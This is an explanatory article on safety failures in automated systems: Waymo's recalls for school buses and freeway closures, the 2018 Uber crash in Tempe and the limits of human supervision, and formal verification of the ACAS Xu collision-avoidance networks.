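On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. It explained that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. Waymo answered that it had significantly improved its performance around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

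Both statements can be true. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential in its summary, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on a small blog whose writers read the document. Without that number and the dates, outsiders cannot calculate a rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. Roughly 35 weeks of school have passed since, and the fleet's weekly mileage has about doubled. If the later incidents were spread evenly over those 35 weeks and only slightly outnumbered the earlier ones, the weekly rate would have fallen by nearly three-quarters. But if they had all happened by March, they fell within some 12 to 15 weeks of school. In that case the November correction may have achieved very little, and some later change would explain why the incidents stopped.

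Waymo's own claim suggests that its citation rate fell by at least 91%. Twelve citations in about seven weeks is 1.7 a week. There were about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November, and by the rule of three from the crash statistics, 20 weeks without a citation puts the true rate below 3/20, or 0.15 a week, with 95% confidence. This assumes that districts issued tickets as diligently as before. A citation also needs a witness or a camera on the bus, and the first known violation, on 22 September, never led to a citation.

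### Three rounds of freeway closures

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks, and five more did so on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures and improved how they responded. Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade told CBS News that the Waymo he was riding in San Francisco that month sped up in a construction zone while police chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

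Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, it attributed the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. New software was meant to recognise the zones better, give them higher priority among the hazards, and slow the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also let remote assistants do more once a car had entered a zone. It started installing the update on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) had reported the return by late July.

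On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. No one was injured. The next day another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had followed an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective action. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its other markets the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in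 California* (Kelety, 2026).

Ten days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for traffic directed by hand, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Andrew Hawkins of The Verge said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that the company had already sent an update to the whole fleet by 23 November. The freeway suspension was still in force.

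### Why a repair may not hold

Engineers probably cannot fix how the software handles closed lanes by correcting a single rule. Waymo's filings do not separate the learned parts of its software from the hand-written ones, but developers of driverless cars generally use recorded driving to train the parts that recognise objects and predict movement. To correct a learned component, they collect or simulate more examples of the situation it gets wrong and train it again. This retraining adjusts weights that also serve other purposes, so it can damage behaviour that was already correct. Pomerleau had this problem on a smaller scale in 1991, when his network could lose its ability to handle curves if it was trained on too many images of a straight road.

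The August 2025 release changed how Waymo's cars behaved at school buses, though nobody at Waymo had set out to do that. The engineers had changed the predictions, which another feature used as its input. Developers guard against such side effects with regression tests, which rerun old situations on the new software to see whether anything has got worse. But the tests cover only situations that somebody thought to include, and a car that would wrongly drive off after fifteen seconds can still pass a test that lasts ten.

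Correcting some faults also makes others more likely. Waymo's cars entered the closed lanes partly because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. If Waymo raises the weight on cones too far, a car with a truck behind it may brake hard at 65 miles an hour for a few cones on the shoulder. The feature that made way for buses also had a good purpose, and Waymo kept it. The engineers had to find a setting that worked for both aims in situations they had not seen.

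Closures are rare and take many forms, which makes all this harder. One can consist of signs on a ramp, a line of cones, a parked truck with an arrow board or an officer waving. Waymo's cars missed signs in Phoenix and drove between cones in the Bay Area. The company's first response, in April, gave the cars better information about closures, which helps most with announced ones. On Interstate 280 the Highway Patrol was slowing traffic with moving vehicles, so the improved software may have had nothing like a construction zone to recognise. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that automated vehicles can identify everything on a road and still often fail to understand context.

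Remote help is of limited use at such speeds. Hawkins pointed out that a car at 70 miles an hour has fractions of a second to respond. It covers 31 metres a second, so even if an assistant answered in three seconds, the car would have travelled more than 90 metres. The assistant can still help after the car has slowed or stopped inside the closure, but by then the car is already among the workers.

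### How many clean encounters would show that a fault is gone

If a car meets about 3/p stopped school buses without making the mistake, that is good evidence that its true error rate per encounter is below p, by the same rule as for crashes. If it makes the mistake once, the number of encounters required rises to about 4.74/p, because at a true rate of p the chance of at most one mistake in n encounters, e^(−np)(1 + np), falls to 5% only when np reaches 4.74.

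Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. If we assume, purely for illustration, that its cars encounter a stopped school bus on one trip in a thousand, the fleet would have over 500 encounters a week during term.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | Encounters needed if one goes wrong | Time for the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 | about 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6 weeks |
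| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 60 weeks |

No finite number of clean encounters can show that the rate is zero, so someone has to choose which row of the table to require. If the old fault occurred once in 100 encounters, 300 clean ones would show that the repair had helped, but a fleet with 500 encounters a week could still be passing a bus illegally every week. It would take 3,000 clean encounters to show a tenfold improvement.

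The formula also assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble those still to come. Three hundred passes at one quiet bus stop are weaker evidence than 300 at different stops. On freeways the cars have failed in groups, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three at a single closure near Burlingame. Cars with the same software will probably make the same mistake at the same cones, so the number of different closures matters more than the number of cars that pass them. Waymo had been back on freeways for 19 weeks before the Burlingame incursion. Even if its cars had entered no closure in that time, the rule of three could not have ruled out a rate as high as about one such incident every six weeks.

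Simulation and closed test tracks can supply encounters much faster. Engineers can vary the spacing of the cones, the light and the traffic thousands of times overnight. These tests are good at exposing a repair that fails, but they are weaker evidence that a repair works, because the engineers choose the variations and may leave out the one that matters. The artificial road scenes used to train ALVINN similarly left out sharp bends.

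### Revising the safety case

A safety case links each claim about a system to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. For school buses, one claim might be that a car that has stopped for flashing lights stays stopped until they go off. The evidence might be several thousand test encounters, and one assumption would be that the software's predictions about the bus have not changed since those tests. If a new release changes the predictions, the claim has no support until somebody repeats the tests, even if no engineer has touched the part of the program that deals with buses. To notice this in time, the developer needs a record of which claims rely on which components.

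New evidence can undermine a claim even when the software stays the same. In continuous assurance, the developer decides before release what to measure in use for each claim, and what result would mean that the claim no longer holds. Medical regulators can require part of this planning in advance, through change control plans. For the buses, the measure could be the number of early departures per thousand encounters. Waymo's monitoring detected the first early departure on 22 September, and its engineers noticed the rising rate in October. After the Austin incident in January, the case would also have needed a new claim about how often remote assistants answer correctly, with its own evidence.

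While a claim has no support, the developer has to decide what the system may still do. Waymo took its cars off the freeways the day after the seven incursions of 18 May, but kept driving near school buses from September until it had installed the correction in November. The argument for continuing is that passengers without a taxi might have gone in cars driven by people, who have more crashes on Waymo's figures and who also pass school buses, as five of them did in Austin within minutes. That argument is strongest against withdrawing the whole service, but the proposal after the Austin violations was only for Waymo to avoid, at certain hours, the streets around schools, where a violation does the most harm and a detour is a minor inconvenience.

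Waymo has made a similarly narrow restriction for floods. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mile-an-hour limit detected flood water that it could not safely cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it changed its maps and weather controls the same day to keep cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. This restricted the operating domain while engineers worked on the software. Floods are harder to exclude than freeways because their locations are not on a map in advance. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

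### Recall, recall query and restriction

When a manufacturer recalls an ordinary car, the owner has to take it to a dealer, and many never do. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can update every car within two weeks. This also makes the recall largely a matter of disclosure. Waymo finds the cause, designs the remedy, installs it and reports the work, and NHTSA does not have to test the result before the cars carry passengers again. Under the terms in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), Waymo must then send eight quarterly reports, followed by three annual ones. Waymo's 17 June filing on the roadworks recall described the remedy in a single sentence. The July version explained the remedy's aims, but neither version gave test results from which an outsider could have predicted what happened in Burlingame.

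NHTSA uses a recall query to check that self-reported repair, and the query can lead it to demand a new or wider recall. The school bus query came 354 days after Waymo finished the update. Much of the evidence came from school districts with stop-arm cameras on their buses and from a television station in Atlanta. Most freeway closures have no such cameras, so a similar fault there could continue for longer unless the company reports it or somebody films it.

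California's DMV acted within six days of the Burlingame incursion because it could modify Waymo's permit without establishing the cause in the software or waiting for a recall to fail. Under the federal process, the cars keep driving while NHTSA investigates whether the remedy was inadequate. California's order puts the burden of proof on Waymo, whose cars must stay off the state's freeways until the company provides evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, welcomed this as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before".

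Waymo can object that the closures had caused no injuries, and in earlier disputes it has cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes. But that figure excludes freeways, and road workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed. The restriction also left the rest of the service running. However, Koopman expects it to hurt Waymo's airport trips, and passengers who switch to human drivers may not be safer. The DMV has not publicly said how many closures Waymo's cars must handle correctly before they may return to freeways. Waymo continues to test there with trained specialists behind the wheel while it prepares its evidence.

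## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a human supervisor as the safeguard

When Uber tested self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, it also relied on a trained employee in the driver's seat, called the operator, to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The ride-hailing company had fitted Volvo SUVs with its own driving software. Shortly before ten at night on 18 March, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The car had recorded what its software detected and planned, and a camera had filmed the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, so investigators could work out what the car and the operator were doing in the last few seconds before the crash.

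### Five seconds of changing labels

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The table follows the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
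| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Staying still or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

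To predict an object's path, the software combined its past positions with the usual goal of that kind of object, such as travelling along a lane for vehicles and bicycles. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. It therefore kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

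At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and it could no longer steer around her. Uber had designed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second at this point, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator to take over, but without alerting the operator. After that second, the car would brake if braking within set limits could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to lessen the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

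The one-second delay probably mattered less than it seems. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the car had begun braking immediately within those limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at over 30 miles an hour. Full braking on that road needed about 21 metres, so it might just have stopped the car in time if the brakes had taken full effect at once. The software lost far more time in the four seconds before the delay, when it was tracking her without predicting where she was going.

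### The safeguards Uber had removed

Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and it named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to stop them becoming complacent. Other contributing factors it listed included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision, probably under the influence of drugs, to cross outside a crosswalk.

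The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the Volvo and Uber systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Volvo's automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

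Until autumn 2017, Uber put a second employee in each car to log unusual events. It then gave that job to the operator, who could do it on a tablet, and used the spare staff to run more cars. This left nobody beside the operator to notice if she stopped watching. The camera inside the car could have shown this, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. The company already knew that operators used their phones. It had caught 18 between April 2017 and February 2018, dismissed nine and retrained the rest.

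Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that crossed the road away from crosswalks, but its software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing there. The company therefore expected operators to handle a common situation that its software could not, and made little effort to check whether they were watching for it.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, but pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The plea agreement reduced the conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Holding her responsible for breaking a clear rule is reasonable, but Uber had already dismissed nine people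 for breaking the same rule, and this had not made its operators reliable.

### Why people are bad at watching machines

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. On her first loop that night, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road where Herzberg would later die, and nothing happened. In all, she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

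People get worse at watching for rare events the longer they watch, even when they try hard. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in Britain in the 1940s, because radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he described asking people to spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter after that.

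Watching gets harder still when people have learned to rely on the machine. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers do two simulated flying tasks by hand while also catching any faults missed by an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges. They caught roughly 80% of these faults when the system's reliability kept changing, but about a third when it stayed constant. The NTSB also noted from the wider research that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so supervisors tend to become less attentive as the machine gets better.

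If supervisors become less alert as the machine improves, their lapses can cancel out the improvement. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses 5% of these mistakes, so one goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. If engineers make the mistakes ten times rarer but the supervisor, who now rarely sees one, misses half of them, one still goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. These numbers are invented, and the real effect may be smaller, but a company can't work out the safety of a supervised car by assuming that its supervisor will stay as alert as before.

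A supervisor who is paying attention may still defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Wrong suggestions may be much rarer in a real clinic, so we cannot estimate from this experiment how many patients automation bias would harm. But there is little reason to think radiologists would be more sceptical of a system that makes fewer mistakes.

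### Losing the skill to supervise

A supervisor also needs to be able to do the job without the machine, and relying on the machine may weaken that ability. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced software that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. One measure of the doctors' skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

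The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But this was a comparison of two periods rather than a randomised trial, and the review notes that a change in the patients, the season or a longer trend could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Three months also seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's help, which would be easier to reverse but just as bad for a patient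 examined without it.

Some evidence for beginners points in the other direction. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that training with such software improved doctors' later examinations, but they studied only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. The software's own benefit is also unsettled. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials led doctors to expect higher detection rates, but that more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this.

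### Rules that assume supervision works

Governments often require human supervision without asking whether people can provide it. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that the evidence does not support the policies' assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. He thought such policies could do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and letting agencies and vendors avoid blame for its errors. The same question applies to the European Union's legal duty of human oversight and to any scheme in which a doctor reviews an AI's prescriptions.

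Green proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of supervision works, and obtain approval after public review, before it uses the algorithm. Uber could easily have met the first requirement by reviewing a few hours of its own video to see how often its operators looked away.

### When a supervisor can help

About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later, although her phone was already streaming the show. It is only one event, but it suggests that people respond much better to an alarm with a few seconds to spare than to a failure they have to notice themselves. Uber's design gave operators little time in an emergency, because the company expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something.

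A supervisor is also more useful when she has information that the machine lacks. Vasquez could have had such information, since anyone looking at Herzberg would have seen a person crossing the road. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving slowly towards the spot could see, from 194 metres away, a colleague standing there with a bicycle. A clerk who sees only an algorithm's score and the data behind it can add much less.

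Vasquez had the authority to brake at any time, but people who supervise algorithms in offices may have the authority to overrule them only formally. If a caseworker has to justify every departure from an algorithm's recommendation but never has to justify agreeing with it, she will probably agree most of the time.

Finally, the supervisor's job has to leave them free to watch without giving them so little to do that their attention drifts. The volunteers in the 1993 experiment caught nearly all the faults the automation missed when monitoring was their only task. But Mackworth's volunteers also had only one task, and they got worse within half an hour. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat with a break after two, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several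 seconds. The chime seems the most useful of these measures, because two hours is still far longer than people can watch without getting worse.

### Drivers, on-board monitors and remote staff in 2026

In a car with partial automation, the customer does the supervising. Nobody has trained her for the job or limited her hours, and no employer reviews video of her at the wheel. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to Joshua Brown's death in 2016 and to a crash in Culver City, California, in 2018. It recommended that manufacturers find better ways to detect whether drivers are engaged and to alert them when they are not.

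In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for such a crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make McGee's inattention possible. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

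Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla took the case to a federal appeal court. In November it was still asking that court to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answer that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

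A trade association of manufacturers supports Tesla, arguing that carmakers should not be punished for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). This argument is less convincing because, based on decades of research, a company that sells a reliable machine can expect the people supervising it to stop watching, and can plan for that. Still, reaching for a phone at 62 miles an hour is worse than letting one's mind wander, and the jury left most of the blame with McGee.

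Employees who monitor a car from inside, like the specialists in Waymo's freeway tests, are easier to manage than customers because their employer can train them, film them, shorten their shifts and give them a partner. But they are not naturally better at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Vasquez was a trained employee with a performance award from the previous quarter.

Waymo's remote assistants don't have to watch a car continuously, because they respond only when the software sends them a question. This avoids much of the problem of vigilance, but it depends on the software sending the question in time. In the Austin school bus case, the software did send a question, and the assistant answered it incorrectly. In Tempe, Uber's software still had a plan to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before the impact and classed that plan as valid, so nothing would have prompted it to send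 a question about a collision. By the time it detected the emergency, only something on board the car could have acted fast enough.

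## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving what a neural network will do

Regulators worldwide require large airliners to carry an on-board system for emergencies in which people may react too late. This system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them how to avoid it. ACAS Xu is a newer system for unmanned aircraft, whose pilots, if any, sit on the ground. Researchers have tried storing its decisions in neural networks. These networks are small and have few inputs, so the researchers could prove mathematically how some of them behave across whole ranges of situations, including ones that nobody has tested.

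### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu takes seven inputs. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The sixth is the time until the two are too close in height, and the seventh is the system's previous advisory. The system uses these to choose one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn either way at 3 degrees per second.

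The designers specified how undesirable collisions and needless alerts were, and a computer scored every advisory in every situation, so the designers did not have to write a rule for each one. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the resulting table covered 120 million situations and took up over 2 gigabytes, even after engineers had thinned it by a factor of 180. Older aircraft computers could hold only about 120 megabytes of it, and getting new hardware certified is slow and expensive.

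The researchers therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores. At first they penalised all errors alike. The network's scores were accurate, but the top two advisories often had nearly equal scores, so a small error could change which one ranked first. They then put a heavier penalty on errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. With this change, the network preserved 90–94% of turning advisories, up from 72–74%. It needed only 2.4 megabytes, and in millions of simulated encounters it did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, because it smoothed over the jumps between the table's entries.

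A later version uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and nine values of the time to lost separation. Each is a frozen system with five inputs, 300 intermediate units and about 13,000 weights, less than three times as many as ALVINN. An engineer can look up any entry in the table, but the networks also give answers between the entries, and some of their answers differ from the table's. Earlier developers had tested collision avoidance in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if there were no failures, the rule of three from the crash statistics would only put the failure rate below about one in 500,000, and only for encounters like the simulated ones.

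### A proof small enough to do by hand

Each intermediate unit in these networks passes on its weighted total if that is positive, and zero if it is not. In symbols, it calculates max(0, z). Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two such units might calculate

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x).

Suppose safety requires that y never exceed 1. Testing x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would find no violation, but it would leave the values in between untested.

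The quickest method that leaves no gaps is to work out the range of each part. As x runs from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so the first unit gives at most 1, and so does the second. Adding these shows only that y is at most 2, which isn't good enough. This sum combines the first unit's highest value, at x = 1, with the second unit's highest value, at x = 0, although x can't be both.

Splitting the range at 0.5, where the first unit switches on, solves this:

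- If x is at most 0.5, the first unit gives 0, so y = 1 − x, which is at most 1.
- If x is at least 0.5, the first unit gives 2x − 1, so y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every x, so the property holds for all infinitely many inputs. The second unit doesn't need to be split into cases, because 1 − x is never negative in this range.

In a larger network, every unit that might be on or off doubles the number of cases. Ten such units give 1,024 cases, and 300 give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No computer could check them all, so a practical method has to avoid most of the splits.

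One way to do this is to bound the units with straight lines. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the graph of max(0, 2x − 1) stays flat and then rises to 1, so it never goes above x, the straight line joining its two ends. Replacing the first unit by x gives y ≤ x + (1 − x) = 1, which proves the property without any split. Unlike the simple ranges, this bound accounts for one unit falling as the other rises.

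### What the first proofs found

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program of the same name that checked ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks. For each property, the program searches for a counterexample, an input in the stated range that makes the network violate the property. It treats the network as a set of equations and at first allows units to break the max(0, z) rule. It then repairs these units one at a time, splitting a unit into on and off cases only after repairing it five times. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists, and the property is proved. Splitting on about 10% of the units often tightened the bounds enough to settle the rest.

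One property was that the network advises a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex took about five and a half hours to prove this for the one network on which the researchers tested it. The full results are below, and the computing times exclude unresolved checks.

| Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
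| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Six others, each on a single network | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Of 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof. These proofs took almost nine days of computing in total, and the longest took 50 hours.

The 35 counterexamples in the second row came from a mistake in the property, not from faults in the networks. The networks are biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they can rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers judged this acceptable. The other counterexample revealed a real fault. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advisory, the network should have advised either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict", but for at least one input it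 did neither. The team planned to retrain the network, after which anyone relying on earlier proofs about it would have to run them again.

### From days to minutes

Proofs have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported the results of a yearly contest for verification programs in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The checks covered the same ten properties as in 2017, some of them on more networks, and each check had a time limit of 116 seconds. Better hardware explains part of the gain, as all three programs ran on graphics processors.

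*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the best programs were converging on one approach. They bound every unit with straight lines, as in the example above. If the bounds do not settle the question, the programs split the problem in two on one unit, calculate tighter bounds for both halves and discard any half in which the property is now shown to hold.

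Some of the networks in the 2026 contest were far larger. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights. But each of those properties covered only slight changes to the pixels of a single photograph. An ACAS Xu property can cover every encounter with an intruder directly ahead, which is a much larger share of the inputs the network will receive in use.

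The results were also worse on some much smaller networks. In one set of 60 checks on image classifiers, chosen to include difficult cases, the best program settled 38. In another set, on networks that recognise traffic signs, no program produced a proof in any of the 45 checks, and the best one found counterexamples in 36. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. One network trained to tolerate a change of about 3% in the brightness of each pixel classified 57% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay the same under such changes for 35%.

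### When the verification program is wrong

Verification programs, like other software, can have bugs. In 2026 the contest organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. These counts may be too low, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They can tell that a claimed proof is false only if another program produces a counterexample.

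In the contest, a program called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 checks on a pair of small vision transformers (a more recent kind of image network), while α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT came tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers on other sets of checks. Its transformer result may be a real advance, but that set could hardly have exposed a mistake, because its designers had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples.

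Rounding causes a subtler problem. The mathematics assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, so Reluplex could not guarantee correct results, as Katz and colleagues acknowledged. In the 2025 contest, some counterexamples violated the property on one computer's hardware but not on another's. The organisers now check every counterexample on one fixed set-up, which makes the contest fair but doesn't show how the network will round its numbers on an aircraft's own computer. A better remedy for bugs would be for programs to write out proofs that a simple, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal.

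### Nobody can write down a pedestrian

Even a flawless proof covers only the properties that somebody has written down. This is manageable for ACAS Xu because each input has a physical meaning, so "directly ahead" is a range of angles and "near" is a range of distances. A camera image might consist of 150,000 numbers, none of which means much alone. To prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, someone would first have to define which combinations of those numbers show a pedestrian, in any clothing, posture and light, perhaps half hidden by a car or pushing a bicycle. Nobody can write that definition, which is why engineers train a network to do the task.

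Researchers therefore take a photograph that people agree shows a pedestrian and prove only that small changes to its pixels will not alter the network's answer. This is useful against someone who tampers with images, but it does not cover images of other pedestrians, which will differ from the original by more than small changes. Uber's software in Tempe could have passed such a check on thousands of photographs and still have failed to recognise Elaine Herzberg.

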